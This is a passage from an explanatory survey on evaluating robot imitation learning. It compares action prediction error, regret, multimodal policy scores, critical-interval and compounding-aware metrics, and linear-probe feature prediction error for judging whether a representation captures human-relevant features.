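Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, used the unsquared distance in a test where each picture showed one or more toy shapes and the model had to pick a point inside any of them. The training data gave only one correct point per picture. On new pictures, the regression model's points were on average 4.02 units from the nearest shape, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for models that could produce different answers for the same picture.

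Computing this score requires the full set of optimal actions. Machado and Antonelo had it because they knew the outline of every shape, but a recording of a person contains only one optimal action per situation. The score also doesn't measure consequences. A predicted action 5 cm from the nearest optimal one might do no harm, or it might hit the laptop.

*Regret* takes consequences into account. It is the total reward lost by taking an action instead of an optimal one:

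Regret(s, â) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, â)

V\*(s) is the highest total reward achievable from situation s, and Q\*(s, â) is the total reward from taking action â in s and acting optimally afterwards. If a collision gives a reward of −10 and nothing else affects the reward, going straight on has a regret of 10, and going left or right has a regret of 0. For the walker whose target is 15 cm to the left, the regret of passing on the right is the reward lost by walking an extra 5 cm.

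A sailing simulation shows how far regret and matching actions can diverge. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the share of matching actions can mislead, both because some situations have several optimal actions and because a few wrong actions can be disastrous. They compared ways of learning a reward function from 5,120 recorded voyages by an expert, whose average total reward was −11.76. Four of their results were:

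| Method | Matching actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching, one approximation | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Policy matching, another approximation | 91.05% | −2,035.15 |
| Multiplicative weights | 85.43% | −395.45 |

The maximum-likelihood method disagreed with the expert in 6% of situations but lost no reward. Policy matching disagreed equally often and earned far less reward, while the method with the fewest matching actions in the table earned the second-highest reward. Most of the lost reward came from a small number of moves into the wind. The set-up gave these moves a weight of −100,000 and every other kind of move a weight between −1 and −4, which partly explains the sizes of the losses, so the order of the methods is more informative than the gaps between them.

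*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends a closely related measure for the same reason, that a difference between the learned policy and the person's policy in a single situation can ruin the task. The measure compares the values of the two policies, both calculated with the true reward function.

The true reward function is usually available only in simulation. Estimating a real person's reward function from the robot's own representation would be circular, because a representation without laptop distance would produce a reward function that does not penalize passing over the laptop.

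A representation also needs less information to score well on regret. If the obstacle is always straight ahead, a robot that always goes right has zero regret without observing anything, so even an empty representation scores perfectly. The task and wall representations also have zero regret there. Regret distinguishes them only in situations where just one side is open. In the mixed recordings above, where the wall representation causes collisions 10% of the time, its average regret is 1 and the task representation's is 0. Scoring by regret therefore requires test situations in which different features call for different actions.

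### Predictors that can give several answers

Another fix is to keep the recorded actions as the target but use a predictor that can represent more than one mode. The simplest version divides the range of actions into bins and gives each bin a probability. With bins for left, straight on and right, a linear classifier can learn to give left and right a probability of 0.5 each and straight on a probability of zero when there is an obstacle ahead. This works well for testing a frozen representation, because the predictor can still be a linear probe. But the number of bins grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. Ten bins for each of a robot arm's seven joints give 10 million combinations.

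Newer methods generate actions from random noise instead of using bins. A *diffusion policy* refines the noise into an action in many small steps, so different noise can lead to different actions. *Flow policies* work similarly. Squared error on a single generated action is still misleading, because a perfect imitator of the people at the obstacle averages 2 while the policy that hits it gets 1. Generating several actions and scoring only the closest one is too lenient, because it ignores the others. A predictor that outputs −1, 0 and +1 always includes the right answer, even though a third of its outputs are collisions.

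*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores together. *Mode recall* is the share of the demonstrator's behaviour in modes the predictor reaches at least once in N attempts. *Off-support mass* is the share of the predictor's actions the demonstrator would never take. At the obstacle, a predictor that always goes right has a mode recall of 50% and an off-support mass of 0. The predictor that outputs −1, 0 and +1 equally often has an off-support mass of one third.

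These predictors can lose modes for reasons unrelated to the representation. Some contain a hidden code meant to record which mode the person chose. Datres and colleagues prove that the code needs at least ln K nats of information to reproduce K equally likely modes exactly (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). But the usual training method penalises the code for carrying information about the action. In a navigation task with four routes, the code distinguished the routes well when the penalty weight was 0.01, missed the accuracy target at 0.02 and carried no information at 0.04. ACT, a widely used method of this kind, has a default weight of 10, which Datres and colleagues say will probably produce policies with a single mode.

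Diffusion and flow policies have a different limitation. Datres and colleagues prove that if small changes in the noise cause only small changes in the action, the policy can't give many widely separated modes a substantial probability. To cover them, it has to switch abruptly between modes or produce some actions that lie between them. At the obstacle, those intermediate actions cause collisions. In two simulated tasks with 16 routes each, a flow policy found all or nearly all of the routes, but only 47% and 41% of its attempts succeeded.

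Even a policy that could represent every mode can also learn to produce mostly one. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the 10 policies took their favoured direction in 97.6% of attempts on average, and the favoured direction varied with the random seed. When the researchers calculated the ideal noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, both directions appeared about equally often. This suggests that the learned network caused the collapse, rather than the diffusion process itself. They attribute the collapse to the random pairing of noise with actions during training. Pairing each action with similar noise instead multiplied the share of the less common mode by 6.0 to 14.6 on three two-mode tasks.

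This kind of collapse can distort a comparison of representations. A predictor that gave one side of the obstacle a probability of 0.976 would have a log loss of 1.88, when the lowest possible is 0.69, even if its representation were perfect. An experimenter who trained one predictor per representation could mistake that difference for information missing from the representation. Training each predictor with several seeds and checking how often it chooses each side would expose the problem.

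Predictors that can give several answers are also slower. In Machado and Antonelo's driving simulations, 100 decisions took 32 seconds with a diffusion policy and 5 seconds with regression, and training the diffusion policy took ten times as long. On a map with several intersections and no prescribed route, a plain diffusion policy varied its path but drove only 51.9 distance units on average, while the regression policy averaged 124.9, always along the same path. Adding a regression objective during training raised the diffusion policy's average to 304.7.

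Another option is to give the predictor information about where the person is heading. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes agents that first predict a future situation and then choose an action that leads to it. If the predicted future has the mug to the left of the obstacle, only one action fits. In a 3D video game, such an agent succeeded 85% of the time after 15 demonstrations, while ordinary imitation levelled off at around 60%. However, poor predictions of the future can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. When used to test a representation, this approach also has the drawback noted earlier, that the future situation may reveal the choice when the representation doesn't.

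### Is it a tie or a hidden rule?

All of these repairs are easier to apply if the experimenter knows when several actions are equally good, but ordinary recordings rarely show this. A camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice, so each situation comes with a single action. If one person went left and another went right in nearly identical scenes, they may have chosen freely, or a small difference between the scenes may have determined their choices. Chia and colleagues point out that the data fit both explanations.

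They studied the consequences in a simulation with four equally good ranges of actions. The observation had 16 numbers, only one of which mattered. Each training set had 1,000 examples, arranged as 1,000 situations with one action each, 100 with 10 each, or 10 with 100 each. With one action per situation, the diffusion policy memorised that action and produced a single mode. Drawing 100 actions from the policy instead of 10 barely increased the number of modes it reached. With 100 actions per situation, the policy spread its choices evenly over all four ranges. The disadvantage of one action per situation disappeared when the training set grew to 100,000 examples.

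One remedy is to ask the demonstrator to act several times in the same situation. This is practical in a simulator that can be reset, or with a planning program that can propose several movements before the robot carries one out. It gives a direct estimate of how much the person's actions vary when the scene stays the same, but that estimate still includes any habit linked to the scene. Someone who goes right in 90% of blue rooms will keep doing so when asked again in a blue room, and only repainting the wall would show whether the colour was responsible.

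## Does a lower action error go with better behaviour in practice?

A lower action error usually goes with better behaviour, but the relationship is loose, and policies with lower errors sometimes perform worse. Robotics researchers have tested this repeatedly because computing an error on held-out demonstrations is quicker than running trials on a real robot. They compute the action prediction error of each policy in a trained set, run each one on the task, and check whether those with lower errors succeed more often. These errors come from complete policies rather than from simple predictors fitted to frozen representations, so they also depend on how well each policy uses its representation.

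Most of the results are *rank correlations* between error and success. A value of −1 means a policy with a lower error always succeeds more often, and 0 means no relationship. A positive value means policies with lower errors tend to succeed less often.

### Counting only the critical moments

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 robot policies in simulation. The policies differed in network design, size, amount of training data and length of training, and each attempted 12 manipulation tasks 20 times. Policies with lower squared error tended to succeed more often (rank correlation −0.61), but the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 10.8% of its attempts. The most successful policy succeeded in 53.3%, although 11 others had lower errors.

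Huang and colleagues blame the averaging of error over the whole recording. Most of a recording shows the arm moving through open space, where many paths work equally well, and these movements contribute most of the error. The grasp that decides the outcome takes up only a small part. Their alternative score, CI-MSE, counts errors only during *critical intervals*, the short periods when accuracy strongly affects whether the task succeeds.

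An AI model chooses the intervals from video, using the same instructions for every task. It scans the whole recording, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. It marks purposeful contact with an object, precise positioning near a target, and difficult or risky handling. For a grasp, the interval starts when the gripper is about 5 cm from the object and ends when the gripper has hold of it. The model leaves out long unobstructed movements, and if the robot attempts the same step several times, the model keeps only the last attempt.

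CI-MSE also aligns the predicted actions with the demonstrated ones in two ways. These policies predict several upcoming actions at a time, so each moment has several predictions. *Temporal ensembling* averages eight of them, as the robot does when it runs the policy. *Dynamic time warping* then lets a predicted action match a demonstrated action one step earlier or later. For example, if a person closes the gripper at the third of four steps (0, 0, 1, 1) and the policy closes it at the fourth (0, 0, 0, 1), the mean squared error is 0.25 without warping and 0 with it.

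Restricting the score to critical intervals helped more than either kind of alignment:

| Score | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error over whole recordings | −0.61 |
| With temporal ensembling only | −0.67 |
| With time warping only | −0.68 |
| With critical intervals only | −0.78 |
| With all three (CI-MSE) | −0.87 |

The overall figures combine kinds of comparison that gave very different results. Among five policies that differed only in length of training, ordinary squared error and CI-MSE each had a correlation of −1.00 with success. Among five that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90 for ordinary squared error and −0.70 for CI-MSE. More data had generally improved success but raised the ordinary squared error.

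On real robots, the results depended on who recorded the demonstrations. In two tasks where the training and validation recordings came from the same data collection, the correlation for CI-MSE was −1.00 in three of four comparisons and −0.40 in the other. In two tasks where different people recorded the validation data, it ranged from −1.00 to +0.40. These numbers are rough because each comparison involved only four policies, but Huang and colleagues' explanation is plausible: a policy can have a high error just because its style differs from that of the person who recorded the validation data.

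### Earlier results from driving and a virtual playroom

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car by imitating an automated driver. They compared each model's squared steering error with how often it reached its destination in an unfamiliar town. Among the half with the lowest errors, the linear correlation between the two measures had a magnitude of only 0.39.

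Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Their steering predictions over time were also similar, except that the model that crashed made a large error in a turn. An error like that barely changes an average over thousands of moments.

Codevilla and colleagues improved the correlation more by changing the validation data than by changing the formula. The best alternative formula reached a correlation of 0.65. Adding images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side raised the correlation for squared error to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether a model can steer back.

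DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes agents whose ranking by action error was the reverse of their ranking by behaviour. Pairs of people played in a simulated room full of toys, one giving an instruction and the other carrying it out. DeepMind trained several agents on recordings of about 550,000 of these episodes. Two agents learned only from the recordings, while two others also practised in the room and received a reward when their behaviour was hard to distinguish from a person's.

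The agents that had practised were worse at predicting people's actions in held-out episodes than the agents that had only studied the recordings. But human judges rated the agents that had practised successful in 47% and 57% of episodes, compared with 20% and 37% for the others. An experimenter who chose by prediction error would have picked one of the two less successful agents.

### Small errors that compound

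A robot that makes a small error ends up in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next action is likely to be worse. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't detect this problem, because every prediction starts from a situation the demonstrator reached.

The damage from an action error depends on whether the robot can recover. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If a mistake spoils only the step in which it happens, the robot loses one step on average. If the first mistake also spoils every later step, the robot loses about 37 on average.

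For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the total loss grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that continuous actions can be much worse. Their theorem covers systems in which the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, and experts whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve no randomness. The learner has n demonstrations of H steps each but doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. For some problems of this kind, a learner can achieve

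error on the expert's data ≤ C₁ε

where ε shrinks as n grows. But for any learner that produces a similarly smooth policy, at least one of the possible systems gives

error when the policy runs ≥ C₂ · min(1.05^H · ε, ceiling)

C₁ and C₂ don't depend on n or H, and the ceiling depends on how smooth the policy is. When H is 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 132. The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each expert's actions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates well risks destabilising the system it is in.

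This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical robots behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid it, such as using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations or having the policy carry out several actions before it observes the scene again. The theorem also doesn't apply to diffusion policies, because their randomness can vary with the situation. They can therefore be useful even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. This fits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that reproducing the exact distribution of demonstrated actions is secondary in robot control.

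Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, come closest to isolating compounding in an experiment. They trained networks to imitate an expert network that controlled a simulated walking figure. The expert always took the same action in the same situation, which rules out ties. The training data contained 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The validation error fell smoothly during training, but the total reward swung sharply, even between versions of the network a single update apart. The swings persisted when the researchers supplied unlimited fresh demonstrations, but averaging the network's weights over many updates greatly reduced them.

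### Moments that matter more than others

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) directly tested whether action errors matter more at some moments than at others. They added random errors to the actions of one trained policy for a simulated box-packing task. One version had small errors throughout, and the other had errors four times as large but only at bottlenecks, such as aligning the lid with the box. The average squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. The success rate fell by 4 percentage points with the small errors and by 40 with the errors at bottlenecks.

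The two versions' errors differed in size as well as timing, so part of the gap may come from a few large errors doing more harm than many small ones. Adding equally large errors while the arm moved through open space would have separated the effect of size from the effect of timing.

Their own score, RACE, accounts for both the unequal importance of different moments and the way errors compound. It sets a tolerance for each moment, based on how much actions differ in similar situations across successful recordings, and ignores deviations within it. A larger deviation lowers the score for that moment and reduces the weight of every later moment in the recording. In eight simulated tasks, RACE had a rank correlation of 0.83 with success, where 1 is perfect. Squared error had a correlation of +0.22, although it should be negative because lower error is better, and the uncertainty interval included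 zero.

Kim and colleagues also tested the score with parts removed, using four of the tasks. Using the same tolerance at every moment lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.42. Keeping the varying tolerance but giving later moments their full weight lowered it to 0.63. This suggests that adjusting for where accuracy matters was more useful than accounting for earlier mistakes, but the intervals around these estimates overlap.

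### Situations that the recordings don't contain

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found a failure that reweighting the recorded moments could not reveal. Cowling compared 82 trained policies over 930 attempts by a small, real robot arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. With the most training data, the rank correlation between error and success across five types of policy was +0.90, meaning that types with higher error tended to succeed more often. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

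Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policy types over longer series of predicted actions than others, and errors grow with the length of the series. But the main problem was that the arm often never moved. For the policy type with the lowest error, 96% of attempts ended this way. The demonstrations included idle periods before the person started, when holding still was the correct prediction, but the person always started eventually.

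After Cowling cut the idle periods from the training data, the success rate of matched policies of this type rose from 5% to 49%, although their error on similarly trimmed validation data looked slightly worse. For another type of policy, the correlation between error and success was −0.81 among attempts in which the arm moved.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of ties between optimal actions. In the Playroom, an instruction usually left the route and timing open, so ties could have raised the error of a successful agent. But agents that practise in the room also learn to recover from their mistakes, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The driving models received a turn command at each junction, so ties between routes are an unlikely explanation there. Critical intervals exclude many harmless differences in route as well as moments that matter little, so Huang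 and colleagues' results can't separate those two causes either. The best evidence on ties is still Datres and colleagues' test of a surgical robot, in which averaging two good grasps produced a policy that always failed.

### From task success to human features

All of these studies compare action error with task success, or with people's judgements of it. None of them measures whether a representation contains the features that people rely on, so a correlation of −0.87 between action error and success doesn't establish an equally strong correlation between action error and a match to human features.

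A robot can succeed at a task even if its representation doesn't match human features, as in the kitchen where the bowl always sits beside the cup. A robot that carries coffee over a laptop also succeeds if the test checks only whether the mug arrives. A policy may also drift off course even when its representation contains every feature the person uses, because how errors compound depends on the policy and the physical system as well as the representation. The weak correlations between action error and behaviour therefore don't prove that action error is an equally weak guide to human features.

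An average error can hide a feature that matters only briefly, including in tests of representations. Suppose the mug is near the laptop in 5% of recorded moments. A representation without laptop distance has a squared error of 4 in those moments and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15. Another representation includes laptop distance but is slightly less precise the rest of the time, with an error of 1.2 throughout. The first representation gets the better score even though it lacks the feature.

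Counting only critical intervals might not solve this problem. Huang and colleagues chose intervals that affect whether the task succeeds, and left out long unobstructed movements. But a person who cares about the laptop might steer the mug well clear of it during such a movement. To test for human features, the experimenter would need to select the moments when those features change what the person does, which requires some idea of what the features are.

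### Action error as a cheap first check

Action error is still worth computing because it takes much less time and effort than a trial. Scoring one of Cowling's simpler policies took about three minutes, whereas each attempt on the real arm could last 30 seconds and someone had to reset the scene. Cowling recommends using the error to decide when to stop training and to catch faulty training runs. By this measure, for example, only the diffusion policies trained on at least 100 demonstrations were still improving when training ended.

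Small differences in action error are a much less reliable guide to behaviour. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) reports that success in one simulated task rose from 53% to 63% during training while the squared action error fell by only 0.3%. In Cowling's tests, four policies of one type, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, had errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm started moving in 2 of ten attempts with one policy and in 3, 6 and 10 of ten with the others.

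Action error is also an unreliable guide when comparing behaviour between tasks. The robot policy in *CogWAM* (2026) improved on both action error and behaviour during training, but its final success ranged from 5 of 20 attempts on one task to 20 of 20 on another. The average error couldn't explain this range.

The error also has to be measured on the actions the policy produces. Diffusion policies train by removing noise from recorded actions, and their validation loss measures how well they do that. In Cowling's experiments, this loss rose to between 2.8 and 5.3 times its starting value, while the error of the policies' actions stayed roughly level or fell. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs after a tenth of the planned training.

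If one representation has a clearly higher action error than another, that is a reason to investigate. Measuring the error separately in situations where only one action is acceptable helps to show, before anyone runs the robot, whether the error comes from lost information or from personal habits and ties between equally good actions.

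## What does feature prediction error measure, and how is it computed?

Feature prediction error measures how accurately a simple model predicts a person's features from the robot's representation. It does not use the person's actions. To compute it, the experimenter needs a set of situations or movements and, for each one, the robot's representation and the true value of every feature.

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues) calls this measure "feature prediction error", but nearly the same calculation exists under other names. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measures how well a model can use a representation of an image to predict the factors that generated the image, such as an object's shape or position. It subtracts the prediction error from 1 and calls the result *informativeness*.

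### The calculation step by step

In *SIRL*, each representation describes a whole movement of the robot rather than a single moment. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample movements. For the simulated arm, Bobu, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, computed the shortest path between each pair, and bent the paths with random forces at up to three points.
2. Label each movement with its ground-truth features, of which the arm has four, and normalise them so that they have comparable scales.
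3. Freeze the learned network and use it to compute the representation of each movement, which in *SIRL* is six numbers.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the features from the representation, using 80% of the movements.
5. Predict the features of the other 20% and average the squared errors.

Let z_i be the representation of test movement i and y_ik the true value of its feature k. With N test movements and K features,

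FPE = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k (y_ik − w_k·z_i − b_k)²

The weights w_k and intercepts b_k come from the regression in step 4. With six inputs and four features, there are 24 weights and four intercepts.

Normalising matters because squared errors depend on units. An error of 10 cm in laptop distance adds 0.01 to the sum if the distance is in metres and 100 if it is in centimetres. In centimetres, errors in laptop distance would far outweigh errors in a feature such as the mug's angle, whose value never goes above 1.

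Random movements can reveal a missing feature that demonstrations would hide, because they include many that no sensible person would demonstrate, such as carrying a tilted mug over a laptop. For example, a representation without laptop distance may predict how people carry an empty mug, but it can't predict the laptop distance of a random movement. This works only if the features vary independently in the sample. If the bowl is beside the cup in every sampled kitchen, a probe can predict the cup's position from the bowl's, so a representation that contains only the bowl's position will score well.

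### Why freeze the representation and use a linear probe?

Like action prediction error, feature prediction error uses a frozen representation and a simple probe so that little of the learning happens during the test. Given enough labels, a large neural network could learn to measure the distance to a laptop from unprocessed camera images, and those images would then score well as a representation.

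Eastwood and colleagues show that the choice of probe can change which representation ranks higher. They compare a noisy copy of the true factors with raw images. A linear probe does well on the noisy copy and probably poorly on the images. A powerful enough probe does better on the images, because it can extract the factors from them exactly, while no probe can remove the noise from the copy.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues choose a linear map because they want the person's features to be easy to recover from few labels. They note that theorists measure a function's complexity in several ways, and that recent experiments support linear maps as a good stand-in for low complexity. If the features are an exact linear function of the representation, one labelled example per dimension, plus one for the intercept, is generally enough to find that function, so a representation of six numbers would take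 seven examples. The arm's raw input of 2,037 numbers would take 2,038, even if the features were a linear function of that input, which they aren't.

Linear probes also suit rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Suppose the probe recovers the person's features exactly, so that φ_H = Wz + b. The person's reward is then

θ·φ_H = (Wᵀθ)·z + θ·b

The last term is the same for every movement, so it doesn't affect which movement is better. The robot can therefore express any such preference by putting the weights Wᵀθ directly on its own representation, without computing laptop distance separately.

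If the probe makes an error e, the reward is wrong by θ·e. The mean squared reward error is at most ‖θ‖² times the mean squared feature error, summed over the features. For example, if the only non-zero weight is 2, on laptop distance, and that feature has a mean squared error of 0.005, the reward has a mean squared error of 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14. The two mug positions in the first example, 0.5 m and 0.2 m from the laptop, differed in reward by 0.6, so the robot would usually still rank them correctly.

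This argument is weaker when the robot learns its reward with a neural network, as Bobu, Liu and colleagues' robots did. A network can use features that a linear probe can't recover, so the linear score may understate how useful a representation is.

Some researchers therefore use flexible probes instead of linear ones, or alongside them. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes a test that fits small two-layer networks as probes on 40% of the data and holds out the other 60%. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, fitted both linear and two-layer probes to a model trained on images of a point moving between two rooms. The linear probe explained 99.77% of the variation in the point's position and the two-layer probe 99.94%, so the representation stored position almost linearly.

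### The alignment formula

Bobu, Peng and colleagues measure the alignment of a robot's representation with a person's as

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The first term is the squared error of the best linear map F from the robot's representation to the person's features, summed over all possible state sequences s. In the second term, dim(φ_R) is how many numbers the representation contains, and λ is the penalty per number, which the designer chooses. Both terms are negative, so a higher ψ means better alignment.

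Feature prediction error estimates the first term. It averages over a sample instead of summing over every possible sequence, and it tests the linear map on movements that weren't used to fit it. The map includes an intercept because, without one, a representation that stored "laptop distance plus 5" might appear to lack the feature.

Feature prediction error does not include the penalty on dimension. Adding the brightness of the room to a representation that already predicts every feature lowers ψ by λ, but with plenty of data the feature prediction error stays the same. A low feature prediction error therefore does not show whether the representation leaves out what the person ignores.

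The penalty can also make an empty representation score higher than one that contains every feature. Bobu, Peng and colleagues recalculated alignment for the *SIRL* data with λ = 0.0001, which gives a penalty of 0.0006 for a representation of six numbers and 0.2037 for the raw input. Even if a linear map could recover all four features perfectly from the raw input, its ψ would be −0.2037. An empty representation can only guess each feature's average. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each guess has an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. The empty representation's ψ is then −0.083 if the error is averaged over the four features, which is higher than the raw input's, and −0.333 if the error is summed, which is lower.

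The penalty also depends only on the number of dimensions, so it is the same for brightness as for laptop distance. Larger representations tend to score better, so Eastwood and colleagues report size separately, as the number of true factors divided by the number of dimensions. This avoids having to choose a λ. On images with seven known factors, informativeness rose from 0.75 with five dimensions to 0.92 with seven and 0.99 with ten. Comparisons of feature prediction error should likewise include the size of each representation.

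The formula can't be computed when φ_H is unknown. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) studied people's preferences for a robot's sounds, videos and head movements without fixing the relevant features in advance. They evaluated completeness, ease of use, size and explainability separately with 42 users. For ease of use, they measured how many interactions the robot needed to learn a user's preferences.

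### A worked example with two features

Suppose a person cares about laptop distance, x₁, and height above the table, x₂. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, all values are equally likely, and the two are independent. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so a probe that always guesses the average, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.083. With enough data, the scores of three representations are:

| Representation | Error on x₁ | Error on x₂ | Average |
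|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁, brightness) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| (x₁², x₂) | 0.005 | 0 | 0.003 |

Neither number in the top row is a feature a person would name, but half their sum is x₁ and half their difference is x₂, so a linear probe recovers both exactly. The same holds for any invertible linear change to a representation. If z becomes Az + c, the probe can make the same predictions by replacing its weights W with WA⁻¹ and adjusting its intercept. Such rotation, scaling and mixing therefore don't affect feature prediction error. This is a deliberate difference from *disentanglement* scores, which are higher when each factor has its own dimension. Eastwood and colleagues point out that an even linear mixture of the factors gets the worst possible disentanglement score, although a linear probe recovers every factor perfectly.

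In the middle row, brightness is unrelated to height, so the probe's best prediction for x₂ is its average value. The error on a missing feature is therefore the feature's full variance.

The bottom row stores the square of laptop distance. No information is missing, since the square root gives x₁ back, but a linear probe can't take square roots. Its best prediction is

x̂₁ = 3/16 + (15/16) x₁²

with a squared error of 1/192, or about 0.005. This is 1/16 of the error from guessing the average, so the penalty for this mild curve is small.

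The penalty can be much larger. *SIRL* also includes a small grid world in which the robot's input contains the angle of the object it carries, from −90° to 90°, and the person cares about the absolute value of that angle. The input determines this feature exactly, but if left and right tilts are equally common, the signed angle has no linear correlation with its absolute value. A linear probe on the signed angle then does no better than guessing the average.

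Distances behave in the same way. Suppose the gripper is equally likely to be anywhere in a circle centred on the laptop, and the representation contains its two horizontal coordinates. By symmetry, a linear probe on these coordinates explains none of the variation in laptop distance. If the representation also contained the square of each coordinate, the probe would explain 96% of the variation. This is one reason to expect raw positions to score poorly even though the features can be calculated from them.

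These penalties correspond to separate parts of the error. For a feature y, let m(z) be its average value among movements with the representation z, let ℓ(z) be the best possible linear prediction, and let ŷ be the fitted probe's prediction. Then

E(y − ŷ)² = E[Var(y | z)] + E(m(z) − ℓ(z))² + E(ℓ(z) − ŷ)²

The variance is the error from information missing from the representation. The middle term is the error from a nonlinear encoding, and the last is the error from fitting the probe to limited data. For (x₁, brightness), all the error on x₂ comes from missing information. For (x₁², x₂), all the error on x₁ comes from the nonlinear encoding. A flexible probe helps distinguish these two sources because it can reduce the error from a nonlinear encoding but can't restore missing information. More data reduces the fitting error, and in a simulator the experimenter can generate as many labels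 as they want from the feature formulas.

### Why ties between actions don't matter

Feature prediction error compares predictions with facts about the situation or movement, which stay the same whichever correct action a person takes. For example, when an obstacle stands directly in the mug's path, people may go left or right around it, so there are two correct actions but only one correct value for the obstacle's position.

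Feature prediction error includes the variance of the features given the robot's observation, much as action prediction error includes the person's inconsistency. This variance is zero whenever the observation determines the features, as in *SIRL*, so the lowest possible error is then zero. The lowest possible error can be higher if, for example, something blocks the camera's view of the laptop.

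The rooms with blue and green walls show the difference. The task representation contained the obstacle's position, and the wall representation contained only the wall colour. Suppose the obstacle's position is 0 for straight ahead (80% of the recordings), −1 for left and +1 for right (10% each):

| Representation | Squared action error | Squared error for obstacle position |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.80 | 0 |
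| Wall | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The wall representation has the lower action prediction error but the higher feature prediction error, because colour predicts people's habits but not the obstacle's position. Its feature prediction error of 0.20 is what a probe would get by guessing the average position.

People's habits can still affect the score indirectly if the test movements come from demonstrations. For example, if everyone keeps well away from the laptop, the score will depend little on how well the representation encodes short distances from it. Sampling movements at random avoids this.

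### Reporting the score

An average over features can hide large differences between them. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports separate errors for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Linear probes predicted the position of the pusher and the position and angle of the block from the representations of three models: LeWM, which is the study's own, and two rivals, PLDM and DINO-WM. The last row below averages their errors:

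| Property | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | 1.888 | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| Block position | 0.006 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| Block angle | 0.050 | 0.446 | 0.187 |
| Average | 0.648 | 0.219 | 0.089 |

DINO-WM has by far the highest average error, although it has the lowest error on two of the three properties. Someone who cared mainly about the block would therefore choose the wrong model if they relied on the average. With a nonlinear probe, DINO-WM's error for the pusher's position fell to 0.003, the lowest of the three models, so the information was present but a linear probe couldn't decode it accurately.

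Squared error can also lead to a different conclusion than other measures. The linear correlation between predicted and true pusher positions was 0.977 for DINO-WM and 0.974 for LeWM, although DINO-WM's squared error was 36 times LeWM's. A correlation doesn't penalise predictions that are consistently too high or have the wrong scale. If every prediction is 1 too high, for example, the correlation is still 1, the highest possible value, but the squared error is 1 instead of 0.

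A raw error is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's variance. If nearly every sampled movement keeps the mug upright, its angle might have a variance of only 0.001. An error of 0.001 would then look small but be no better than guessing the average. R² solves this by comparing the error with the error from guessing the average. In the worked example, R² for x₁ is 1 when the representation contains x₁ and 0.94 when it contains x₁² instead.

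*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) instead uses a baseline probe trained on shuffled targets, which pair each representation with the wrong values. It keeps each quantity in physical units and reports the error of a probe trained on the real targets as a percentage of the baseline probe's error. A score of 100% means the real targets were no easier to predict than the shuffled ones. Unlike guessing the average, this baseline includes the extra error a probe makes when it fits noise.

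Neither baseline shows whether training improved the representation, so Bobu, Liu and colleagues also included a network with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a wide enough random network can also give a very low probe error, which makes this comparison essential for large representations.

Small details of the procedure can also change the result. In Singh's training logs, R² ranged from 0.9305 to 0.9974 across a set of networks, which means the unexplained share of the variation differed by a factor of about 27. When Singh tested the same networks with one procedure on identical images, R² differed by only 0.0006, so nearly all of the difference in the logs came from how Singh had measured it.

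*RARA* (2026) uses *ridge regression*, which penalizes large weights, to predict an object's position from the representation of a robot's camera images. It first compresses the representation from 1,024 numbers to 32, then fits the regression with a penalty of 10. It holds out whole recordings instead of scattered images.

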